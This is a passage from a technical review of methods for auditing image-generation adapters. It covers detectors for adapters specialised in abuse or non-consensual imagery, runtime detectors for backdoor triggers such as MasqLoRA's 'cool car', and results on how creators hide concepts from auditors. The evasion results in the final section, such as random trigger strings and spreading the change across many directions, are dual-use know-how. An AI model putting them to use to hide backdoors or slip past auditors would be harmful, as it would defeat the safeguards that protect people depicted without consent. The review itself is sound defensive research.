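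The law also restricts methods that don't search for prompts. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse material, points out that current techniques for extracting training pictures require prompting for the material, which violates US law. Suriyakumar and colleagues also rule out Yuan and colleagues' concept test as unlawful for abuse material, because it needs pictures of the suspected concept.

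New laws ban AI models specialised for generating abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery. According to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), how to determine whether a model is "specialised" is an open technical question. Two teams have tried to answer it for adapters without generating images. Suriyakumar and colleagues, at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, run the adapted model on random noise and record what happens inside it. Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine the weights without running the model at all.

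### Running the model on noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues published their method, Gaussian probing, in April 2026. It starts from the same kind of random noise as ordinary picture generation, but with no written prompt. The adapted network denoises each sample of noise for 30 steps. At every step, the software records the activations of a chosen layer, meaning the numbers that the layer passes on to the next one. It then averages them over all steps and samples:

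$$\Phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\nu_j)$$

Here $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_m$ are the noise samples, $T$ is the number of steps and $H^{(t)}$ is the list of activations at step $t$. The average has the same length for adapters of any rank.

A linear classifier, trained on labelled adapters, then multiplies each number in the average by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging about (0.2, 0.5) for ordinary adapters and (0.6, 0.4) for sexual ones. Weights of 1 and −1 would give −0.3 and 0.2, so a threshold of zero would separate the two groups.

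The reason to expect such a difference is that a small correction $\Delta$ to the weights shifts the activations by approximately

$$H(\Delta) - H(0) \approx J\,\Delta$$

where $J$ measures how sensitive the layer is to each weight. A correction to weights that hardly matter during denoising changes the average very little, however large it looks in the file. A classifier that works on the raw weights has no such filter. But this also means that an adapter has to affect the network without its trigger. If its corrections responded only to "zq4vhn", Gaussian probing would have almost nothing to measure.

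The method also takes a lot of computation. With 1,024 noise samples, it runs the network 30,720 times per adapter, about as often as generating several hundred pictures would. The software never runs the decoder, so no picture appears, but the 30 denoising steps end in a compressed grid that a decoder could turn into one. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider the method legally viable, but a platform might want its own legal advice on this point.

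### Content or dataset?

The controlled study used legal material. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures from several public datasets and 1,000 on adult pornography from three others, after removing anything that Thorn's software flagged as possible child abuse material. They randomly varied the rank, learning rate, number of pictures, length of training and choice of layers, so that a classifier could not tell the two groups apart by their training settings. The study covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev.

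They compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that received 256 random combinations of the raw weights in each layer. When the training and test adapters came from the same datasets, both methods were nearly perfect. A harder test left one ordinary and one pornographic dataset out of training entirely. Both methods still did well, but the raw-weight classifier did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and Gaussian probing only on SDXL.

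Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that the raw weights did well because they contain information about the dataset itself, not only about sexual content. To show this, they trained classifiers to tell pairs of datasets apart. A method that responds only to sexual content should succeed when one dataset is ordinary and the other pornographic, and fail when both are of the same kind. Gaussian probing roughly followed this pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. Classifiers using the raw weights could also separate two ordinary datasets or two pornographic ones.

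This shows that a classifier could use the dataset as a shortcut, but not that it did so in the harder test. Recognising datasets it has seen doesn't directly help a classifier with one it hasn't. On SDXL, where Gaussian probing beat the raw weights, it too seemed to respond partly to the dataset.

A second experiment provides better evidence of a shortcut. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected about 1,000 public SDXL adapters from CivitAI and used their listings, preview pictures and user reports to sort them into ordinary and sexual ones. The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two sexual adapters score 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the sexual adapter scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives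 1.

Both methods scored about 0.92. But a classifier given only the overall size of the change in each layer did about as well as the one given the raw weights. The sexual adapters had a median rank of 64, against 32 for ordinary ones, and a higher median learning rate, so their creators had probably trained them to make larger changes. A creator can alter these settings without altering what the adapter produces. When Suriyakumar and colleagues equalised the sizes, the raw-weight classifier got worse but Gaussian probing did not.

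### Tests on illegal adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested adapters specialised for child sexual abuse material, working through organisations authorised to hold them. The researchers neither possessed nor trained any such adapters themselves. The classifier had to label each adapter as ordinary, adult or illegal. The ordinary and adult adapters came from CivitAI.

Gaussian probing recognised every illegal adapter. The last column below gives a rough upper limit on the true miss rate. If the true rate were above that limit, a perfect result would happen less than one time in twenty.

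| Base model | Illegal adapters | Recognised | Upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

Even these limits assume that the tested adapters are typical of those in circulation. Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold where the adapters came from and how the authorised bodies obtained them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check how varied the adapters are. If a few people made most of them, the classifier may have learned partly to recognise those people's habits. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the groups are separable in these data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

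The raw weights did worse here, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87. With so few illegal adapters and so many numbers per adapter, a classifier can easily learn patterns that are only coincidences.

Gaussian probing wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.2% of those for FLUX. The FLUX test used only four noise samples per adapter, compared with 512 for the other two, because of computing and security constraints. Gaussian probing also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult adapters. Some of these may have been trained on illegal material, since nobody had verified their training data.

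### A fingerprint of what the adapter writes

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues published their method, which reduces the correction $BA$ in each of the 16 cross-attention value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to its leading left singular vector, $u_1$. For the toy matrix from earlier, this fingerprint would be $(1,\ 0)$. The method would discard the strength of 5, the input direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the whole second pair. A simple classifier then sorts adapters using the 16 vectors, which contain 12,480 numbers in total.

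An ordinary processor can compute the fingerprint without a graphics card. It doesn't even have to multiply $B$ and $A$ together. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, set out a standard shortcut, which first writes the two factors as

$$B = Q_B R_B, \qquad A^\top = Q_A R_A$$

where the columns of $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Then

$$BA = Q_B\,(R_B R_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top$$

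and the matrix in brackets has only $r$ rows and $r$ columns. For a rank-16 correction to a 1,280 by 768 matrix, the computer decomposes 256 numbers instead of 983,040. Multiplying the result by $Q_B$ gives the left singular vectors of the full correction.

SCOPE uses the right singular vectors because it searches for words that trigger the adapter. Africa and colleagues use the left singular vectors. In their single-pair model, these depend only on what the adapter adds, not on its trigger or strength, apart from an arbitrary sign that the software has to align.

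Real corrections contain more than one pair. Let $\tau$ be the strength of the part that writes the main subject, and $\rho$ the strength of everything else. If $\rho$ is smaller than $\tau$, the angle $\theta$ between the fingerprint and the subject's direction satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\rho}{\tau - \rho}$$

With $\tau = 5$, the fingerprint is at most about 6 degrees off when $\rho = 0.5$, but could be off by 42 degrees when $\rho = 2$. The argument is therefore strong for an adapter that learned one dominant thing and weak for one that learned several things about equally well. In "Window Light", the light may be nearly as strong as the face, in which case the leading direction could reflect either or a mixture of both.

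Two experiments support using the left side. On a benchmark with seven subject categories, the leading left vectors scored an AUROC of 0.979 and the leading right vectors 0.822. Combining them brought no improvement. Africa and colleagues also trained some adapters with randomised captions. The fingerprint identified their subjects at least as well as with real captions (1.00 against 0.99), so the words in the captions cannot explain the result.

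### What the score of 0.976 measures

The benchmark contains 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one harmless concept. Of these, 300 cover faces grouped by apparent age, 300 cover animal genera, 100 each cover birds, scenes and objects, 47 cover textures and 10 cover land seen from above. The classifier distinguished each category from the other six with an average AUROC of 0.976. When Africa and colleagues shuffled the labels, the score fell to 0.50, the level expected by chance.

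Although the classifier's AUROC was near 1, its accuracy averaged over the categories was 76% when it had to choose one of the seven. That is far above the 14% expected from guessing, but it would still mean many mislabelled files on a large platform. The classifier mostly confused birds, scenes, textures and other natural images with one another.

Each category also came from its own dataset, so part of the score could again reflect the dataset. Africa and colleagues tested this with birds, which appeared in two of their datasets. A detector trained on birds from one dataset and tested on birds from the other scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the direction, compared with 0.957 when it trained on both. The fingerprint contains some information about birds themselves, but the score for a known dataset overstates how well the detector would do on a new one.

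It is also less clear that the directions are what matters. A classifier given only the eight largest singular values from each layer, without the directions, scored 0.959. These strengths alone identify the category almost as well as the fingerprint, which uses no information about strength.

### Age as a stand-in

Africa and colleagues used a proxy, a harmless property related to the one they care about, and trained no harmful adapters. Their proxy was the apparent age of ordinary synthetic faces. They cite earlier child-safety research that took the same approach, including *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025). A safety team could train a detector with a proxy like this without handling illegal material.

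The detector sorted 300 adapters into child, youth and adult classes with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one dataset, so differences between datasets cannot explain this score. Africa and colleagues also trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adults' and children's faces, with children making up 10% to 90% of each mixture. The detector's estimated probability of "child" rose steadily with the share of children's faces and passed the midpoint when that share was about 55%, although the detector had not been trained on mixtures.

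This is good evidence that the weights record the age of the people in the training pictures. It is much weaker evidence about abuse material, which combines children with sexual content, because the proxy covers only age. An age detector would flag an adapter that a parent made from family portraits. It would not respond to sexual content, and an adapter trained on both might have a leading direction unlike that of an adapter trained on either alone. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't guarantee that the detector would work on adapters trained on abuse material.

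A classifier with three possible answers must give one of them even for an irrelevant adapter, such as one for a cathedral. Africa and colleagues therefore measured its confidence on 627 adapters unrelated to age. The probability of its most likely answer averaged 0.367, close to the 0.333 of an even split, and never exceeded 0.7, their threshold for a confident answer. A platform could use that threshold to leave unrelated adapters alone, whereas the classifier used with Gaussian probing always picks the most likely of its three groups.

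The detector's output was just as uncertain for 100 harmless adapters of people without age labels, averaging 0.40 and again never exceeding 0.7. Africa and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector responds to age and not to faces in general. But people have an apparent age even without a label. Unless each adapter mixed people of different ages, a detector that worked on new faces should have classified many of these adapters as adult with high confidence. The detector may work well only on adapters similar to those it was trained on, in which case it would raise few false alarms but miss many harmful ones.

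### Other base models, and the two methods compared

Africa and colleagues repeated the work on SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX, with a separate classifier for each. The table gives the AUROC for the seven categories and for two narrower tests.

| Base model | Seven categories | Age | Animal genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| SDXL | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.940 |
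| FLUX.1-schnell | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.998 |

The FLUX result matters because most of the adapters in the institute's survey are for FLUX, which SCOPE doesn't cover. The fingerprint avoids SCOPE's difficulty with FLUX because it doesn't require computing how the network would respond to a text.

It also doesn't depend entirely on cross-attention. On a small set of 120 adapters, it identified the subject equally well from corrections in the feed-forward and projection layers, so a platform could probably build a version for adapters that change only those layers. Africa and colleagues did not test corrections in the text encoder, which Gaussian probing can cover. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding measurements from the text encoder raised the share of sexual adapters that Gaussian probing found in the controlled study by 28 percentage points.

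Africa and colleagues also ran Gaussian probing on their own adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The fingerprint did better on age (0.993 against 0.967) and animal genus (0.987 against 0.860), and slightly worse on the seven categories (0.976 against 0.986). The comparison probably understates how well Gaussian probing can perform, because they recorded activations from only one part of the network, and Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that their method works best with several layers. Combining the two methods gave up to 0.995 on the seven categories, which suggests that they make partly different mistakes.

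Because the fingerprint takes much less computation than Gaussian probing, a platform could run it on every upload and keep Gaussian probing for uncertain cases. However, only Gaussian probing has been tested on illegal adapters.

### What else researchers have learned from adapter weights

Both methods build on earlier attempts to treat adapters as data. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) trained 3,900 adapters on photographs of celebrities and predicted five features of each person, such as facial hair, from the adapters' weights. They listed detecting harmful adapters as a possible use.

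They also identified a basic problem with the numbers in the file. Doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves the product unchanged, so the two versions behave identically. More generally, for any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $G$,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = BA$$

An ordinary neural network that received $A$ and $B$ unmodified predicted the celebrities' features with 72.4% accuracy. A network designed to ignore such differences reached 91.3%.

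Han and colleagues solve the same problem by first converting every adapter into its singular vectors and values. Their classifier predicted facial features with an AUROC of 0.896, almost the same as the specially designed network (0.895). It did less well on bird traits, at 0.737, so some kinds of content are harder to recover than others.

An adapter's weights can also reveal the artistic style it learned. In *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) trained adapters on the work of 140 artists. Adapters of the same artist formed clusters, although they had learned from partly different paintings. A studio might use this approach to train an adapter on its own drawings and search a platform for others with similar weights. But Liu and colleagues used one rank and one training recipe, and real uploads vary in both. When Africa and colleagues tried the method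 on the rank-16 adapters in their benchmark, where the recipes varied, it scored only 0.673.

The layers that Liu and colleagues found most useful also differ from those used in the fingerprint. Feed-forward layers separated the artists best, and cross-attention layers separated them worst. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-attention mainly reflects the prompt, and their captions used random triggers instead of words for the style. A platform looking for copied styles might therefore need to examine different layers from one looking for particular kinds of subject.

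In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress adapters of synthetic faces into shorter codes and rebuild the adapters from them. They found directions among the codes that corresponded to features such as baldness or glasses. Moving a code along the baldness direction, for example, made the rebuilt adapter draw the same person bald. The same edit also worked directly on the adapter's weights. Less definite features, such as an oval face, were much harder to change.

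This suggests that an auditor could use software to describe a hidden face in general terms before anyone generates it. However, the evidence is limited to one base model and synthetic people. Adapters of the same person also appeared in both the training and test data, which makes the software look better at predicting features than it would be for people it wasn't trained on.

### What a category flag leaves out

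For "Window Light", these methods might at best show that the adapter depicts an adult woman, without revealing her name or the carrier prompt. A classifier for sexual content would probably label the file as ordinary, correctly, because the creator trained the adapter on ordinary portraits. The harm comes from the lack of consent, which can't be detected in the weights.

Flags are also hard to check where these methods are needed, because moderators cannot lawfully generate the suspected images. If CivitAI screened the 868,069 adapters its users trained in one month, a false-flag rate of 1% would produce about 8,700 wrong flags.

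A classifier also can't recognise a category it wasn't trained on. Africa and colleagues tried to get around this by scoring how unusual each adapter looked compared with the rest. This worked for textures (0.96) and scenes (0.92), but was no better than chance for age (0.49). Once someone has thought of a category, adding it is fairly easy, at least under controlled conditions. Three example adapters per category gave an average AUROC of about 0.87, and 80 gave about 0.97.

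## Can a trigger be caught when someone uses it?

A service that runs adapters on its own computers sees the prompts its users type, while a moderator with only the file does not. If the creator of "Window Light" types "zq4vhn woman on a beach" into such a service, the service only has to decide whether that one prompt sets off hidden behaviour. *When LoRA Betrays*, which introduced the backdoor attack MasqLoRA, rejects prompt-level checks as a way to audit shared adapters because they would require exhaustive testing. That objection is much weaker when users supply the prompts.

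Most detectors of this kind learn how a model behaves on harmless prompts and flag prompts on which it behaves differently. Three older ones often serve as baselines. T2IShield looks for a token that makes the other tokens' attention maps resemble its own. NaviT2I masks each token in turn and measures how much the network's early activations change. UFID generates pictures from several altered versions of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures are too alike. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that UFID works mainly against attacks that always produce the same picture. Newer attacks may change only one object or the style, while the rest of the picture still varies.

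### Turning attention up and down

SET, a detector from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, deliberately disturbs the model and measures how far its output moves. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ in a cross-attention layer by a factor $\lambda$:

$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary output. Smaller factors spread attention more evenly over the tokens, and larger ones concentrate it on the token with the highest score.

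Suppose two tokens have values of 10 and 0. If their scores are 1 and 0, the ordinary output is 7.3. It falls to 5.5 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and rises to almost 10 at $\lambda = 7$, so the squared shifts are 3.3 and 7.2. If a trigger raises the first score to 3, the ordinary output is 9.5 and the squared shifts become 9.4 and 0.2. The trigger makes the output more sensitive to $\lambda = 0.2$ and less sensitive to $\lambda = 7$, so there is good reason to try both.

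SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 and records the shifts over the first five denoising steps. A small network turns these measurements into a point $z(p)$ for each prompt $p$. Training on 1,000 harmless prompts gathers their points around a centre $c$ and sets a radius $R$. SET then flags a prompt if

$$\lVert z(p) - c\rVert^2 > R^2$$

Li, Li and colleagues also prove that harmless and triggered prompts separate for factors close to 1 if their average sensitivities differ. The proof doesn't show that a backdoor must make these sensitivities differ, and it doesn't cover a factor as large as 20, so the evidence for SET is experimental.

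SET was tested against five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 harmless and 500 triggered prompts for each. The average AUROC was 0.951 and the average accuracy 84.8%. Accuracy was at least 96.9% for three attacks but only about 65% for the other two, EvilEdit and IBA. EvilEdit rewrites attention matrices so that an everyday phrase such as "beautiful cat" becomes a trigger, while IBA uses sentence structure as its trigger. SET's AUROC for IBA was 0.929, so its scores separated harmless from triggered prompts well, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. A service that had never seen the attack would have no obvious way to correct the cutoff.

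The detector is also very sensitive to its settings. Training it on 800 harmless prompts instead of 1,000 reduced the average AUROC to 0.618, and training it on 1,200 reduced it to 0.445, which is worse than guessing. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that extra prompts enlarge the harmless region, but this can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends on the order of the distances from the centre, not on the radius. The headline result may depend a good deal on settings that happened to suit the test.

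### Predicting the next denoising step

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, leave the model undisturbed and check whether denoising takes its usual course. At each step $t$, their detector, NDDL, reduces the attention weights, the half-finished picture and the estimated noise to a list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$. These include how concentrated the attention is and how much the noise estimate has changed since the previous step. A small network, trained only on harmless prompts, predicts the next list, $\hat r_{t+1}$. The prediction error is

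$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

NDDL averages the errors over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score, $a(p)$. It flags the prompt if

$$a(p) > \mu + m\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for harmless prompts, and $m$ sets how strict the test is. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and $m = 3$, the threshold is 1.9. A prompt with window averages of 0.9, 3.2 and 1.0 scores 3.2, so NDDL flags it. The average over all three windows is only 1.7, so without the windows the prompt would have passed.

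Li, Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. Across five attacks, accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 97.2% to 98.7% on SDXL. They also tested one attack on each of two transformer models, with accuracy of 91.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3% on PixArt-α. They did not test FLUX, but it is also a transformer, so these results are encouraging.

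NDDL can also locate the trigger within a flagged prompt. It replaces one token at a time with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "with", and measures how far the score falls:

$$C_i = a(p) - \operatorname{median}_v\, a\!\left(p^{(i \to v)}\right)$$

Here $p^{(i \to v)}$ is the prompt with word $v$ in place of token $i$. Suppose "a photo of a cool car" scores 3.2. If the median score is 3.1 after replacing "photo" and 1.0 after replacing "cool", the drops are 0.1 and 2.2, and "cool" is probably part of the trigger. Using the median limits the effect of any one awkward substitute.

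The search could be slow. Trying nine substitutes for each token in a 20-token prompt takes 180 more runs, or about 11 minutes at Wu and colleagues' speed of 3.6 seconds per picture. That is practical only if few prompts are flagged.

### Comparing successive noise estimates

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, use a simpler signal, which they call temporal noise consistency. It is the mean squared difference between the network's noise estimates at neighbouring steps:

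$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

On harmless prompts the difference follows a fairly steady pattern. A trigger tends to produce a spike as it pulls the picture towards the attacker's target. From 500 harmless prompts, the detector computes a mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step, and it flags a prompt if at any monitored step

$$\text{TNC}_t > \mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$$

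The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at steps where harmless prompts vary most to 6 at steps where they vary least. A fixed multiplier of 2.5 would cause many false alarms because the detector checks about 30 steps. If the differences were independent and normally distributed, a harmless prompt would exceed the limit on at least one step about 17% of the time.

Average accuracy was 86.1% across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In tests with fewer attacks, it was 83.5% on version 1.5, 78.5% on SDXL and 81.1% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Collecting the signal takes almost no extra computation because the network already computes the noise estimates, whereas UFID has to generate four pictures per prompt.

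An auditor can apply this test without access to the weights if the service provides a log of its noise estimates. The test might therefore suit a closed service such as the furniture maker's, though the auditor would have to trust the log. The service would also have to record its guidance factor, the setting that exaggerates the prompt's effect. Wang and colleagues found that a baseline recorded at a factor of 7.5 worked poorly for pictures made at other factors.

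### Results on a backdoored adapter

Most of these attacks alter the base model, but MasqLoRA hides the backdoor in an adapter. Li, Liu and colleagues tested five detectors, including another recent method, STEDF, on a MasqLoRA adapter that responded to the trigger "cool car". "Exact recovery" is the share of triggered prompts in which the detector correctly identified every trigger token.

| Detector | Accuracy, SD 1.5 | Accuracy, SDXL | Exact recovery, SD 1.5 | Exact recovery, SDXL |
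|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 68.1% | 65.8% | – | – |
| T2IShield | 81.3% | 86.8% | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| NaviT2I | 91.3% | 90.7% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| STEDF | 97.5% | 96.3% | – | – |
| NDDL | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

If a service recovers a trigger's exact words, which searching the weights can't guarantee, it could then look for them in its older logs. Long triggers were harder to recover exactly. When a different attack planted the sentence "I like this photo." as the trigger, NDDL's exact recovery rate fell to 89.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 84.3% on SDXL.

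The 1,000 triggered prompts all contained the same two-word trigger, so they give little evidence of how NDDL would perform on other backdoored adapters. The baselines also raise doubts about how well these figures would hold up in another laboratory. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.8% for NaviT2I against EvilEdit, while Wang and colleagues report 66.1%, and the rates in *BlackMirror* work out to 72%. The studies used different prompts, and at least two used different trigger phrases, but the gap is large. I expect NDDL's accuracy would fall in an independent test, though nobody can say by how much.

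### When triggered prompts are rare

The even split between harmless and triggered prompts makes accuracy look more useful than it would be in practice. If a share $\pi$ of all prompts contains a trigger, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that a flag is correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

NDDL's 98.2% accuracy on MasqLoRA means 36 errors in 2,000 prompts. Li, Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these were false alarms. If half were, $s$ is 98.2%, $f$ is 1.8%, and 98.2% of the flags in the test were correct. On a service where one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, the same rates would produce about 98 correct flags and 18,000 false ones per million prompts, so about one flag in 185 would be correct.

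If all 36 errors were false alarms, there would be about 36,000 false flags per million prompts. Even if none were, a test with 1,000 harmless prompts could miss a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false flags per million. A service could make the threshold stricter, but it would need to test tens of thousands of harmless prompts to know whether that had worked.

Li, Xu and colleagues report false-alarm rates, averaged over eight attack settings, of 45.3% for T2IShield, 48.8% for UFID, 9.3% for NaviT2I and 15.1% for their own detector, BlackMirror. At that rate, BlackMirror would wrongly flag about 151,000 prompts in a million mostly harmless ones.

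### Would an honest trigger raise the alarm?

A benign adapter's trigger also changes the picture sharply, by design. NDDL flags any prompt that pushes denoising far enough off its predicted course, so it might wrongly flag "ohwx woman", the trigger for an ordinary portrait adapter, as an attack. The papers on SET, NDDL and temporal noise consistency report no test on a benign adapter's own trigger.

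One of the five attacks in *Backdoor Sentinel* comes closest to testing the detector on legitimate triggers. Wang and colleagues used ordinary *DreamBooth* software to train a model that draws a dog toy when the prompt contains "<dog-toy>". Someone who just wanted pictures of the toy could train much the same model, and would consider every detection a false alarm. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector had an AUROC of 0.813 and an accuracy of 74.9%, which suggests that it would flag many legitimate triggers too. The evidence is only moderate, because the harmless test prompts didn't mention dogs, and the detector may have responded partly to the subject.

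*When LoRA Betrays* compares how similar "car" and "cool car" are inside different models. The similarity in a harmless adapter stayed close to the base model's, but it fell sharply in the backdoored one. However, "cool" presumably had no special role in the harmless adapter, so the comparison doesn't show how that adapter's own trigger would affect the similarity.

BlackMirror avoids part of the problem by comparing the picture with the prompt. It lists the objects in both, then varies the prompt to see whether any mismatch persists. Without varying the prompt, it wrongly flagged 93% of harmless prompts, so innocent mismatches are evidently common. BlackMirror would probably miss the face in "Window Light", because the prompt and the picture both include a woman.

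A service could include each adapter's disclosed trigger in the harmless prompts it uses to set the threshold. A flag would then more often point to something the listing left out. For "Window Light", a flag on "zq4vhn" would be useful even though the adapter contains no backdoor, because a moderator would want to know about an unlisted string that changes the picture so much.

### Prompts the service never sees

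All these detectors can catch a trigger only once somebody types it. That may not take long if the trigger is an everyday phrase such as "cool car", and *When LoRA Betrays* predicts that attackers will prefer common words. A service that monitors the early denoising steps could stop generation before the picture is finished.

Only the creator and the people he tells are likely to type a private string such as "zq4vhn". They can download "Window Light" and use it on their own computers, where no service checks their prompts.

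## What happens when the creator tries to conceal the concept?

A platform that holds the file can examine "Window Light" before anyone types its trigger, but the creator may know how auditors work and can alter the file before uploading it. In the simplest model of an adapter's correction, $\gamma\,w a^\top$, he can choose the cue $a$ almost freely by picking a different trigger, and he can change the strength $\gamma$ with one multiplication. The output direction $w$ is harder to change because it encodes the face he wants to keep. Concealment should therefore weaken cue-based methods most. Published test results are mostly consistent with this, though they cover only a few ways of hiding a concept.

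### Replacing a name with a random string

The easiest way to conceal the concept takes no extra effort: the creator writes "zq4vhn" in the captions instead of the woman's name. Qiu and colleagues measured how this affects SCOPE, their search for a prompt that aligns with the adapter's leading input directions. They used 58 pairs of adapters of people, and the two adapters in each pair differ only in the trigger. The scores are average target-concept discrepancies, and a score of 0.3 or less counts as a match.

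| Base model | People | Readable trigger | Opaque trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Real | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Invented | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| SDXL | Real | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| SDXL | Invented | 0.212 | 0.358 |
| Both | All | 0.129 | 0.252 |

The overall average is still under 0.3, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that SCOPE continues to expose substantial evidence of the concept. But they don't report how many searches succeeded, and the average could hide many failures. If two thirds of the adapters scored 0.20 and the rest scored 0.356, the average would be 0.252 and a third of the searches would have failed. For the invented people on SDXL, even the average missed the threshold. If successful searches in that group averaged 0.25 and failed ones 0.45, about half of the ten searches failed.

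The invented people matter most for a case like "Window Light". On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SCOPE scored worse on them with opaque triggers (0.292) than on their readable adapters when it followed random directions instead of the leading ones (0.258). Taken at face value, this suggests that the weights contribute very little to the search when an unknown person has no readable name. Much of the remaining resemblance might come from the final comparison of pictures, or from photorealistic portraits looking somewhat alike.

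However, the two scores come from different adapters, because nobody has reported the random-direction control on the opaque ones. If a face tied to an opaque trigger appears less readily in ordinary portraits, random directions would score worse than 0.258 on those adapters, and the leading directions might still be helping. If the face appears more readily, random directions would score better and SCOPE would look even weaker. Yuan and colleagues found that plain descriptions of a celebrity worked far more often when the trigger was unrelated to the person, which is some evidence for the second possibility. The gap between the two scores is also only 0.034, with ten people in each group. Running the missing control would take fairly little work because the adapters already exist.

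SCOPE seems to hold up better on real people. It scored 0.224 on them with opaque triggers, compared with 0.396 for random directions on the readable adapters, so the leading directions probably help even when the captions contain no name. It is unclear which words those directions lead to, because Qiu and colleagues only print example prompts from adapters with readable triggers. The base model may also account for part of this result.

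### When the auditor already has photographs

A random trigger string offers much less protection against someone who already suspects a particular concept. Yuan and colleagues' concept test takes about ten pictures of the suspected concept and checks whether the adapter has changed how the network denoises them. They tried it on adapters for 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters, with triggers unrelated to the subject. The test was 94% accurate for the celebrities and 92% for the cartoons, compared with about 92% for both when the triggers were ordinary.

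The celebrity percentages suggest that each condition had 100 yes-or-no decisions. If so, missed concepts fell from three to none with unrelated triggers, and false alarms rose from five to six. This supports the claim that the test does no worse with unrelated triggers, but gives little support to the claim that it does better.

Yuan and colleagues think the improvement is real. They suspect that odd triggers lead to stronger memorisation, and they attribute the improvement to this rather than to the test. Their evidence is that a simpler method they ran for comparison, which generates pictures from an ordinary caption and has no information about the triggers, improved too. Its accuracy on celebrities rose from 53% to 75% with one way of checking the pictures and from 57% to 77% with another. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure memorisation directly.

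The test's design is another reason its results don't depend on the trigger. The prompt matters most in the first half of denoising, and during that half the test omits the adapter's changes to the cross-attention layers, through which text influences the image. The remaining effect depends mainly on how the network processes the images themselves.

So if the woman in "Window Light" suspected somebody had made an adapter of her, she could give a platform ten photographs, and the random string would probably not prevent the platform from detecting it. But Yuan and colleagues did not study creators who train an adapter specifically to defeat the test. They expect that catching those creators will require different assumptions and new detection methods, and they warn that stronger defences may be too slow to use across a whole platform.

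### A creator who knows how the search works

SCOPE relies on the main subject appearing in a few leading directions of each layer's change, so a creator who knows this could try to spread the change over many directions. Qiu and colleagues tested this by retraining adapters to do so, and a measure of how concentrated the change was fell by 90%.

The creator wants an adapter that still works. After the alteration, 86.2% of the adapters still produced the right person from their own trigger, and SCOPE exposed all but 4.0% of those. Qiu and colleagues don't say how many adapters they altered, but their description of the test suggests it was the 29 adapters of people for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with readable triggers. The percentages fit that number exactly if 25 adapters still worked and SCOPE failed to expose one of them.

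If so, the true escape rate could be much higher than 4%. Let $p$ be the chance that a working adapter escapes. The probability of seeing at most one escape in 25 is

$$(1-p)^{25} + 25\,p\,(1-p)^{24}$$

This falls to 2.5% when $p$ is 20.4%, the upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval that starts at 0.1%. The test is therefore good evidence that this alteration usually fails, but it doesn't rule out a success rate of one in five.

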